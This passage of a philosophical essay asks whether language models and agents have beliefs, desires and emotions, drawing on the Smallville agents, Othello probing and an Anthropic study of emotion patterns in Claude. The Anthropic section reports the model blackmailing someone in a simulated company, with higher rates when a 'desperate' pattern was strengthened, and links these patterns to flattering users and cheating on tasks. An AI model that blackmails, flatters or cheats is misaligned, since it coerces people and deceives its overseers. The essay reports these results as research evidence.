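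What people say about chatbots also changes easily. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and others watched no video. They then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, while the machine and tool videos made no clear difference. Nine months later, the researchers found the same pattern in a study with 604 people.

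The models were the same whichever video people had watched, so these ratings are poor evidence of what the models have in common with us. They might still affect reference, since a word can shift to a new referent, as "Madagascar" did. If people spend decades saying "it believes" about chatbots, the word could come to cover whatever state chatbots are in. "Chatbots have beliefs" would then be true, but only because "belief" had changed its reference.

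Grzankowski and colleagues also describe a way to avoid relying on the ordinary word "belief". Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. His account may leave out much of human belief, but they think it still picks out a real but simpler mental kind, which they call "F-belief". A language model might have F-beliefs even if it has no beliefs in the full human sense. Like Mallon and Stich's "core-fear", the new term leaves open what the ordinary word refers to.

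### The party in Smallville

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether language agents have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with a memory and a way of making and carrying out plans. The paper's main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville.

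Each agent records its observations in English in a file called its memory stream. The language model, GPT-3.5, scores these memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as events unfold. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do, and changed the plan in response.

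Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the agents against several theories of belief and desire. Under what they call narrow dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The agent whose goal is to hold a party meets this condition. It also counts as having beliefs under interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent makes good sense of its behaviour. Its goal of holding a party explains how its many conversations are connected. Under wide dispositionalism, belief also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. If the agents lack these dispositions, they are at best borderline believers under Schwitzgebel's version of this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires.

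These are theories of what belief is, not of how the word refers, so each gives a different description for the agents to fit. Agreement among them is reassuring only if one of them describes what "belief" names. Narrow dispositionalism is also open to Block's worry about liberalism. On this view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, a very simple program could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that helped it reach a goal.

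Each memory of an agent in Smallville is a separate sentence, which the program can delete without changing the others, and the same sentence can affect both what the agent says and what it does. Eliminativists doubt that human brains contain states like this. Suppose they are right, and that a belief must fit the demanding core description. On a purely descriptive theory, the agents could then have beliefs even though people have none. On a causal-descriptive theory, the referent of "belief" must also have been at work in people when they used the word. Since nothing in people would fit the core description, "belief" would refer to nothing, and the agents would have no beliefs either. Both results are unattractive, which is a reason to prefer a less demanding description.

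Freire and colleagues are more sceptical, finding "no strong evidence" that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them. They accept that saying a chess program wants to protect its queen can help people predict its moves, but they hold that this implies nothing about what the program is really like.

Some of this disagreement is about Dennett, whose work both papers use. Freire and colleagues take him to offer only a strategy for prediction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his remark that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On that reading, having a belief consists in nothing more than being predictable in this way. The quotation favours the second reading, but someone who thinks that "belief" names an inner state will still want to know what is happening inside the system.

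### Inside the models

Researchers have begun to look for internal representations in language models. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's moves. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found representations of places and times in the larger Llama-2 models.

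Freire and colleagues warn that researchers may be able to read information off a network that the network itself does not use. In the Othello study, changing the representation changed the output, which largely resolves that worry. The representation also fits some platitudes about belief: the moves so far produce it, it can match the board or fail to, and it guides what the model does next. But the model was not trying to win, and nothing in it clearly corresponds to wanting, so the representation lacks the connection to desire that even the modest core requires.

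*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports 171 patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, including desperation and calm. These patterns tracked the emotional tone of a conversation and predicted whether the model would flatter a user or cheat on a task. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) summarises and criticises these results.

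In a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone, it did so 22 percent of the time. When the Anthropic researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72 percent. When they did the reverse, it fell to zero. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

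Whether the model was desperate depends on the theory of reference and on what desperation is in people.

| View | Was the model desperate? |
|---|---|
| Thick description, including sleepless nights and a racing heart | No |
| Thin description: a state that poor prospects cause and that makes drastic acts more likely | Probably |
| Causal-historical, if desperation is an inherited bodily mechanism | No |
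| Causal-historical, if desperation is a functional kind | Only if the pattern does the same job as human desperation |

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the pattern does what an emotion does. They argue that an emotion helps a person interpret a situation and then reorganises how she deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to escape, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in the model, whose computation has the same fixed structure at every step. They would accept that an AI system had emotions, even without a body or a biological brain, if researchers found lasting changes in its attention, its processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses.

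Their standard is reasonable, but the model's fixed structure is weak evidence that it fails to meet it. A person's brain activity changes during a moment of fear, but the wiring that carries it hardly does. A language model's activity, including how much weight it gives to different parts of a text, also varies with what it is processing. Someone would have to measure whether the "desperate" pattern changes that weighting and for how long.

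Goldenberg and Gross also argue that human emotions have no consistent pattern in the brain, so a consistent pattern in a model looks more like a concept of an emotion than an emotion. This fits poorly with their view that any system that works in the right way can have emotions. If emotions are functional kinds, the same emotion could take many physical forms in brains and a single form in a machine.

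Their distinction between an emotion and a concept of one is still the most serious difficulty for the Anthropic team's conclusion. A novelist has to represent desperation to decide what a desperate banker would do next, but she doesn't have to be desperate herself. Similarly, strengthening the pattern might have made the model write as a desperate character would, without putting it into anything like the character's state. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* describes work by Wang and colleagues, who traced the components that help to produce emotional expression in what models write. Finding these components does not show that a model has the emotion, just as finding the muscles that produce a scowl does not show that the person scowling is angry.

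An intentional state is also about something. Someone who is desperate usually wants a particular thing and fears that she won't get it. Finding a pattern called "desperate" does not show that the model wants anything. A better test would give the model a goal and then, without using emotional language, make the goal harder to reach. The test would check whether the pattern grows stronger, changes how the model pursues the goal, and fades once the model reaches it.
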